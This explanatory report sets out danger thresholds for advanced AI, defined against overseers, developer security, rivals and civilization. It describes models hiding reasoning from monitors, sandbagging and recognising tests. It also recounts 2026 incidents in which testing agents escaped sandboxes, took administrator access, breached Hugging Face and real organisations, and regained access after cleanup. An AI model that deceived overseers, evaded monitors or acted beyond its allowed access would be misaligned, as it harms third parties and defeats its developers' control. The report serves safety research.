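# Which comparison sets the danger threshold for an advanced AI system

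## What a danger threshold measures

Developers of advanced AI and the governments that regulate them try to decide beforehand how capable a system may become before it needs stricter safeguards or should not exist at all. They usually do this by setting a threshold. A danger threshold is the lowest capability at which a system would probably succeed if it tried to cause a specified bad outcome against a specified opposition. People often leave the opposition unspecified, so they can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

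Suppose four people examine the same AI system. A tester finds that it can mislead her about its abilities. A security engineer finds that it can escape the closed environment where the tests run. An industry analyst finds it no stronger than either of two competitors' best systems. A defence planner concludes that it could not defeat the rest of the world. Only the tester and the engineer call the system dangerous, although all four findings are correct.

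The tester, the engineer, the analyst and the planner each measure a system's capability against a different opposition, called a comparison class. The tester compares it with the overseers, who are the people that directly test, monitor and correct the system, together with the AI tools they use. The engineer compares it with the developer's security, meaning the technical and organisational barriers that keep the system, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its credentials within the limits the developer has set. The analyst compares it with rival systems, which are other AI systems of similar capability, from the same developer or from others. The planner compares it with an AI-assisted civilization, meaning people, institutions and material resources together with all the AI that works for them.

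### The five parts of the definition

Before "dangerous" becomes a claim that evidence could settle, somebody has to name five things: who acts (A), who opposes (D), which outcome counts as success (O), what probability of success counts (p), and how long the opposition has to respond (t). The danger threshold is then

C* = the lowest C at which P(A achieves O | A has capability C and attempts O, D opposes, D has time t to respond) ≥ p

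More time usually helps the opposition, so C* rises with t. It also rises with p, since a surer success takes more capability.

The actor may be one running copy of a model, all the copies of that model, or several different models together. The difference can be large, because once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. If each copy has a 5% chance of getting past some barrier and fourteen copies try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because all the copies might fail for the same reason, or the first failure might alert the defenders. Even so, testing a single copy does not establish whether all the copies together meet the threshold.

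Outcomes differ just as much. People can lose control of an AI system at a lower level and keep it at higher ones, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out. A system that escapes a test environment has achieved something, but far less than one that governs a country. Even developers who agree that they want to prevent catastrophe set different thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI company xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

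In everyday speech, "probably" means that p is above one half. For an irreversible outcome, a cautious regulator might set p at one in a hundred, and the same system could exceed that threshold but not the everyday one. Jackson and colleagues, who compared the leading developers' cyber thresholds, complain that most developers give no probability and count a model above the threshold as risky and one below it as safe. The actual chance of success presumably rises gradually from one model to the next, so where to put the threshold is partly a matter of choice.

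A threshold Meta adopted for cyberattacks, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, includes response time. It concerns a model that can find and exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". Magic, a small AI developer, came closer than most to specifying all five parts. One of its conditions was that a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The actor is a person with a model, since companies mostly write their thresholds with misuse in mind, but the form is the same. Magic did not specify how large a substantial chance is or how well the owners defend the infrastructure.

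The formula also simplifies capability to a single number, though a system might be excellent at hacking and poor at lying. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says that researchers disagree about which sub-capabilities matter, and that a separate limit on each capability will usually miss a system that is moderately good at two things that are dangerous together. With two capabilities, the threshold is a curve on a graph instead of a point, and nobody knows how to draw the equivalent for ten. The *Playbook* concludes that current methods do not yet allow precise thresholds for loss of control.

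### Fixed and relative thresholds

Many published thresholds are fixed. They classify any system with a listed ability, such as designing a pathogen, as dangerous, without stating a comparison. A relative threshold explicitly names the opponent, so the capability it requires changes when the opponent changes.

OpenAI's framework contains both kinds of threshold. (The version quoted here is from April 2025; Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026.) A model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "High" cyber threshold includes automating attacks from end to end against "reasonably hardened targets". The next level, "Critical", includes finding and exploiting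 unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. When the company announced in September 2026 that its model Astra had reached that level, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the ability in terms of the targets, "many well-protected systems". Protection that is good in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028, so an unchanged model could drop back below the threshold.

The 2021 date in OpenAI's biological threshold fixes how much a novice attacker could do without the model. The threshold's wording leaves out those who would have to stop the attack (firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA, public health services and vaccine makers). But OpenAI does consider defenses when it explains why a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new agent would be Critical. It cites millions of deaths and "few available societal safeguards", which is an estimate of defenses as they stood in 2025.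 If a civilization could detect any new pathogen within days and vaccinate against it within weeks, the same ability to design one would be far less dangerous.

So a fixed threshold is a relative threshold set by someone who assumes that D will not change. Anthropic came close to stating this assumption in a definition that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, under which reaching a capability threshold signals a meaningful rise in risk if the model stays under "the existing set of safeguards". Carnegie Endowment (2024) made a different assumption about D when it proposed tripwire capabilities. A tripwire marks a model that would pose a risk to society as it is now if the developer deployed it widely without the relevant mitigations, so the test leaves out the developer's own precautions.

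A fixed danger threshold assumes that the defenders an AI system faces do not improve. The size of the resulting error depends on how fast they improve and whether the improvements help them stop attacks. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) presents a simple model of the first factor. As computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a dangerous "Capability X" appears first in the models of the largest investors, then in those of middling companies, and finally in those of individuals. Meanwhile, the same improvements let the largest investors build even more capable models. By the time a criminal can train a model with Capability X, defenders may have much better models for finding and blocking attacks, in which case the fixed threshold overstates the danger.

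The same paper raises the objection that some technologies favour the attacker so strongly that a better model does not help the defender much. A very capable system for predicting protein structures may still find no cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. In such cases, the relative threshold hardly moves as the defenders' AI improves, and a fixed list of abilities is a reasonable substitute for it. A fixed list seems more suitable for biology than for software, where defenders can at least use the attackers' tools to find flaws in their own systems first.

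Opposition also changes for reasons that have little to do with the defenders' models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a cycle in which a society identifies a risk from AI, works out possible responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. It treats resilience as the capacity to keep repeating that cycle. Resilience is always to a particular threat, as *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) stresses, so a society can raise the threshold for phishing without raising the one for engineered pandemics. Current resilience efforts may not have raised the threshold, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them uneven and largely untested.

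A recent proposal mixes the two kinds of threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want common safety standards to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December. The limits would be relative, because they would move as human abilities change and as confidence in safety techniques grows. But the main measure would be perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity depends only on the model, so somebody would have to work out which score corresponds to which lead over people, and repeat the work whenever people got better tools.

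### Capability and motive

The formula is conditional on an attempt. It gives the chance that a system would succeed if it tried, and it is silent on whether the system ever will. The chance of the bad outcome is a product:

P(outcome) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Crossing a danger threshold makes the second factor large. The first could still be close to zero.

Researchers have kept these two questions apart for some years. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by a group from several AI companies and universities, assigns them to different tests: dangerous-capability evaluations for what a model could do, and alignment evaluations for its propensity to do harm. OpenAI drew a similar line in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which lists something its systems had done and something a system might be able to do as separate reasons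 for concern. The company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level.

Capabilities and propensities are harder to separate in practice. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) aimed to review mainly capabilities, partly because research on propensities is sparse. But one of their eight properties is self-preservation, defined as a model's attempting to resist shutdown, which sounds more like a propensity than a capability. They acknowledge that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish.

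A system's motives can also distort measurements of its capability. It may deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, so that its measured capability is lower than its real capability. P(attempt) may also change as capability grows. A system that expects an attempt to fail has a reason to behave well for now, so its good behaviour below a threshold is weaker evidence than it seems of how it will behave above the threshold.

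### Four terms

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) records that writers whose main worry is takeover instead call a system misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Strong enough safeguards might still control a misaligned system, but Uuk and colleagues add that how strong they must be depends on how capable the system is.

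Takeover is the lasting removal of human control over the world's future by one or more AI systems. The term does not cover a few people using an obedient AI to subjugate everyone else, a danger that might be just as bad and that *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses alongside takeover.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to mean a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. In this report, it means a position from which an attempt at takeover would succeed. The position may be held by one AI agent alone (a unilateral advantage) or by a set of agents able to act together (a coordination advantage). The advantage is relative to what the rest of the world has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world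 in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now.

The first critical try is the first time an AI system would succeed at taking over if it tried, so that avoiding takeover depends on what the system chooses. The "try" is the developers' try at building a safe system, so it can pass without the system attempting anything and without anyone noticing. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the periods on either side of this point "Before" and "After".

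### Why the choice of opposition matters

The choice of comparison determines when testing by trial and error stops being safe. Engineers usually make new technology reliable by letting it fail, finding out why and changing the design. This works only if someone can still notice and correct the failure. For the system that the four people examined, trial and error is already unsafe if the overseers are the only barrier to a catastrophe, since the system can mislead the tester and she may never learn that a trial went wrong. It is also unsafe if the developer's security is the last barrier, since the engineer found that the system can escape. If rival systems could contain it, or if it would have to defeat a whole civilization, people could still catch it, study what happened and build the next one differently, even after it had deceived the tester and escaped from the engineer.

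## Danger relative to the people and tools that check the system

An AI system reaches the oversight threshold when it would probably succeed if it tried to deceive its overseers about its behaviour or its work. For example, it might hide that it had broken a rule, or submit faulty research that looks sound. In the formula, the opposition D is the overseers, the outcome O is their false belief, and t is the time they have for checking.

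The formula concerns attempts, so an honest mistake that a reviewer misses does not count. It is still a bad sign, because the reviewer would presumably also miss a deliberate error that looked the same.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose overseers think there is a 20% chance that a new system is misaligned, and they give it a test that an aligned system passes 95% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to under 3%. But if a misaligned system can fool the testers and also passes 95% of the time, the chance stays at 20% after a pass, and the overseers cannot tell from the result which case they are in.

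Overseers' mistakes weaken correction as well as testing. Developers shape a model partly by rewarding behaviour that overseers judge to be good, so when the overseers misjudge, training rewards behaviour that only looks good.

A system above the oversight threshold may still be unable to harm anyone who resists, because writing a convincing false report takes different skills from escaping a test environment or defeating an army. The harm comes when people believe the report and act on it, for example by giving the system access to a bank's payments or deciding that its successor is safe to release. A system far above the threshold could do little damage if its overseers have little access or authority to grant.

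Overseers are usually the smallest of the four kinds of opposition, with a team inside one company and perhaps a few outside testers. But overseers use AI too, so the developer can update their tools with each new model. For example, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a monitor, could detect misbehaviour by its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The threshold therefore rises as the overseers' tools improve, though these may improve more slowly than the systems they check.

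### How oversight changes with the gap in capability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with games. One model, the "Houdini", tries to get around oversight and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. The researchers had many models play each other in both roles, and gave each model two Elo scores per game, one for each role. Elo is the rating system of competitive chess, and it turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

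P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_H is the Houdini's score and E_G is the Guard's. The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal, about 24% of the time when its score is 200 points lower, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points lower.

They then compared these scores with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the slope of the line differed a good deal between games and between roles.

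| Game | What the Guard does | Role that gains more from general capability | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers look for the one player secretly working against them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two models arguing for opposite answers and picks one | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor inspects programs for hidden faults | Houdini | 10.0% |
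| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

Oversight generally succeeds even less often as the capability gap between the overseer and the system grows. The 51.7% success rate for debate, the apparent exception, is hardly better than having no overseer, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

The slopes matter more than the percentages for whether overseers can keep up by using newer AI. Suppose every new Guard is d points of general capability behind the system it checks, and that both roles are on the straight part of their lines, with slopes m_G and m_H. The system's lead in the game is then

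E_H − E_G = constant + (m_H − m_G) × g + m_G × d

where g is the system's general capability. In a game like Mafia, where m_G is larger, the lead shrinks as both sides improve, even though the Guards never catch up in general capability. In a game like Backdoor Code, where m_H is larger, the lead grows until the overseers lose, even though the gap d never widens.

The backdoor result is less alarming than its slope suggests. More capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the Guard than those of weaker models. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% estimate is less reliable than these game results because it comes from the fitted lines and assumes that skill does not level off.

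Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which is then trusted to check the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose both slopes are 1, the system is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points each, each step succeeds about 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time, the highest rate for any number of steps in this example. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is best. The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

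These games are simple. The researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, the debaters could not collude against the judge, and role-playing an escape is very different from actually escaping. Links in a real chain of oversight might also fail together. The researchers suggest that more realistic games could estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They also calculate that if each new model brought a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below one half at the seventh model. But treating a lost oversight game as a loss of control assumes that the overseers are the last barrier.

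### What overseers can see of GPT-6 Astra

Like other reasoning models, Astra works through a problem in words before it answers, and a monitor can read this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the chance of detecting misbehaviour this way monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability was lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, compares three monitors. One read only the chain of thought, one saw only the model's actions and outputs, and one saw everything. The first and third monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence they needed. The difference narrowed when Astra wrote more. The monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra, although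 its mistakes about Sol account for some of the difference.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. To measure this, testers give a model a problem and an arbitrary rule for its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra obeyed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar rise in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. It also estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes. The figure for Sol was under four minutes. The institute cautioned that its estimate for Astra might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

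So Astra could do more than Sol without leaving a written trace. This is a finding about capability. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to evade them. Astra also seemed unable to hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which would limit undetected misbehaviour to tasks that need little written reasoning.

How easily a system can deceive its overseers depends heavily on what it is hiding. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be incriminating enough for a monitor to catch without seeing the model's reasoning. Deliberately poor test performance is harder to detect because a model that holds back looks much like one that cannot do the task. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Astra may therefore be above the oversight threshold for hiding its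 capabilities but below it for hiding that it has just sabotaged a server.

Some of the alarm was about later models. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers of the network repeatedly so it can do more computation before producing each word. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, asked OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it has not yet found the cause.

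### When the system recognises a test

A test is also weaker evidence when the system can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, looked for signs of it in Astra's chain of thought. At the same reasoning-effort setting, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

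In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of baseline runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and it judged that because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to its coding agent. Astra's responses received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown any. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is better evidence than a contrived test can give, but the filter catches only awareness that a model writes out, and Astra writes out less of its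 reasoning than Sol did.

Evaluation awareness can make bad results harder to interpret too. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated. The institute could not yet say whether Astra would also attack real targets, or whether it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation.

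### AI on the overseers' side

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports evidence in the overseers' favour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and exploiting badly specified goals. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to the small model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator.

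The best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was unequal because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

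In another experiment, closer to the problem overseers will face, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. In a related project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and found that the agents outperformed human researchers.

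If these results hold up, overseers can repair known faults faster with each generation of AI. But an agent can only work on a fault that a benchmark or audit detects, and a system above the oversight threshold may have failures that neither detects. The agents also needed watching, as a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods as cheating. Most of these were reruns of the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

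Research is harder to hand over to AI when nobody can score its quality. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may also make the same mistakes. In that case, adding AI reviewers gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent.

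### One tired reviewer and a team with a month

A system might be able to deceive one reviewer at the end of a shift but not a team of ten with a month to investigate. It is above the oversight threshold for the reviewer and below it for the team, because the team has more people and more time. The threshold therefore depends on the oversight budget (the people, time, tools and access available for checking) as well as on the system.

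A larger budget raises the threshold only if it adds new ways of noticing a problem. Suppose each reviewer misses 70% of deceptions. If ten reviewers err independently, about 3% of deceptions get past all of them. But if a fifth of deceptions are of a kind that none of them can recognise, and each reviewer still misses 70% overall, about 21% get past all ten. A hundred more reviewers like them would barely lower that figure. A month of review therefore helps much more if the team uses different methods than if ten people reread the same transcript.

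The tests of Astra show how limited testers' time and access can be in practice. Apollo had access to the model's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra while it acted as an agent, and the institute had limited time for the tests it did run.

Daily use strains the capacity to check the system even more. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, which it says takes significant computing power, but people still have to decide which alerts to pursue. In the replay of employees' tasks, the monitor attached lower-severity flags to 13.62% of Astra's responses, or about 7,400 of them. A team could read them all in a month. If the developer leaves them to one reviewer instead, a system that was below the danger threshold during testing can be above it in daily use, even if the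 system hasn't changed.

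## Danger relative to the developer's security

The security threshold is the lowest capability at which a system would probably succeed if it tried to act outside its developer's limits, for example by reaching an outside network or running unsupervised copies. In the formula, the opposition D is the developer's security, and t is the time before somebody notices the breach and stops it. This security should still hold when a system has deceived its overseers. A blocked network connection, for instance, stays blocked even if nobody suspects the system would try to use it.

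### Getting out, staying out and taking over

Different outcomes O require quite different abilities. A system may be able to leave a test environment by exploiting a single flaw in the surrounding software, or with almost no skill if someone has left a connection open by mistake.

To keep operating outside the developer's control, a system needs a copy of its weights that the developer cannot delete, hardware powerful enough to run them, and some way to keep using that hardware once people start looking for it. A small model could run on an ordinary computer almost anywhere, but the largest need expensive specialised chips whose owners would probably notice the load. If a system sends commands to the outside world while its weights stay on the developer's machines, it has left the test environment, but the developer can still stop it by switching those machines off.

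If the system took over the developer's infrastructure, that remedy might no longer work. To do this, the system would have to gain administrator control of the machines it runs on, then keep that control against staff who know the machines well and can cut the power. If it succeeded, it would not need to move elsewhere, because the weights and the hardware are already there.

### Security as a choice

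The usual scale for comparing developers' security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. Each of its five levels is defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the states with the most capable hackers, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

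RAND's scale rates a developer's defenses against people trying to get in, but a model under test is already inside. A developer might guard its weights at a high level and still run its tests in an environment that a capable model can leave. The incidents of 2026 therefore show that particular test environments were weak, but they do not place any developer on the scale.

Stronger security is more expensive and less convenient, so each developer decides how much to have. Suppose one company tests a model on machines with no network connection, and another lets the same model download software through a shared internal service. If the model can exploit that service, it is above the security threshold at the second company but below it at the first. The first company's isolation also makes some tasks slow or impossible, because they need outside software.

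OpenAI made this trade-off in its research environment. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that some of its work needed web browsing or software packages, and that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as the company then understood it. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access for this kind of work. This raised the level of capability a model needed to get out, although OpenAI's models were no less capable at the end of July than at the start.

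A safeguard raises the threshold only if it lowers P(success | attempt). OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during one hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround its public products. That mostly lowers P(attempt), and a system that tried anyway might succeed as often as before. OpenAI also uses a second model to check risky actions before they run, and in preliminary experiments this automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This kind of safeguard makes an attempt less likely to succeed, so it raises the threshold.

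### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. To see their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and ran the models without the standing instructions and automatic review that its products have. The models worked as agents, each on its own task, in an environment designed to keep them off the public internet. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

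In May, a team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to a shared internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI discovered the administrator access on 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the service. It took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

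Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part. But those agents achieved things that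 METR doubts a single agent of similar ability could have done, even with far more time. Testing the agents one by one would have made OpenAI's security look stronger than it was.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July, twelve days after they had reached the internet and nine days after the break-in began.

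An alert about its own systems led OpenAI to the connection. On 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure and opened connections that may have exposed some of it to the internet. One of the models involved, from the same family as Astra, regained access using material that earlier agents had left behind. This happened two weeks after OpenAI thought it had dealt with the first compromise. None of the other incidents came as close to a takeover of a developer's infrastructure.

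Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The company stopped the hacking test and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, but it later found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. On 25 July it also stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it.

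Hugging Face closed the routes that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. To reconstruct the attack from about 17,600 logged events, it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Commercial AI providers' safeguards had failed to distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out.

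The agents had done surprisingly little to hide from people. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task, and an overseer who read it would have recognized the attack. But OpenAI had mainly monitored reasoning in its employees' coding work and paid less attention to research tests. So the agents got past the company's security without having to exceed the oversight threshold.

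OpenAI has since extended that monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover all work in which a model uses tools. Severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It has also separated its network barriers so that a failure in one should not open the others. According to OpenAI, the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert did reach people on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but they let the test continue.

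### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results.

All six took place in environments supplied by an outside testing company, Irregular. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Anthropic had also not applied the filters and monitoring it uses for public models, though the models had had their usual safety training.

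Three models each affected a different organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

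The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that its target might be real but persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped the attack. Anthropic finds this mildly encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three, but it warns against drawing conclusions from isolated cases.

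The earliest of these breaches dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either. Only the public software registry where Mythos 5 had published its package responded quickly, when its automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review, and four days later told the organisations it could reach. It has promised to monitor tests more closely and check its partners more strictly. The incidents also led to a temporary halt in AI training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry whose summary is AI-generated.

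The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident at the same time. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Out-Law, a legal news service, adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents what not to do online.

In 10 of 122 AISI test runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. All the attempts failed and AISI knows of no harm, according to passages of its technical paper quoted in Willison (2026). AISI itself noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. It opened an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily,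 then ended the tests and quarantined the environments.

Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, while AISI's ten were about one in twelve. The two rates are hard to compare because the tasks differed and many of the runs Anthropic reviewed may have had no open connection. But even Anthropic's low rate would produce about four breaches in every 100,000 runs, so a developer that runs tests on this scale can't rely on breaches being rare.

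These cases are weaker evidence about capability than the one at OpenAI. Claude used only basic techniques and had an open connection to the internet, so leaving the test environment took almost no skill. That is little evidence of whether it could have defeated a real barrier. OpenAI's agents defeated real barriers, including some that the company had strengthened only days before.

Anthropic's and AISI's cases also show that a developer's security has to extend to the environments where outside testers run its models. Irregular's environments were outside Anthropic's direct control, and AISI's belonged to a government. When a developer gives testers a model with its safeguards removed, the danger threshold depends on the least secure place where that model runs.

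### Escape without takeover

Containment failed at two leading developers and a government institute within a few months, and the wider world recovered each time. Hugging Face cut the agents off, the software registry removed the malicious package, and the developers shut down models or stopped tests. None of the three organizations reported a model that kept running beyond its control. A system can therefore be capable enough to get past a developer's security, and so be above the security threshold, while still being below the takeover threshold.

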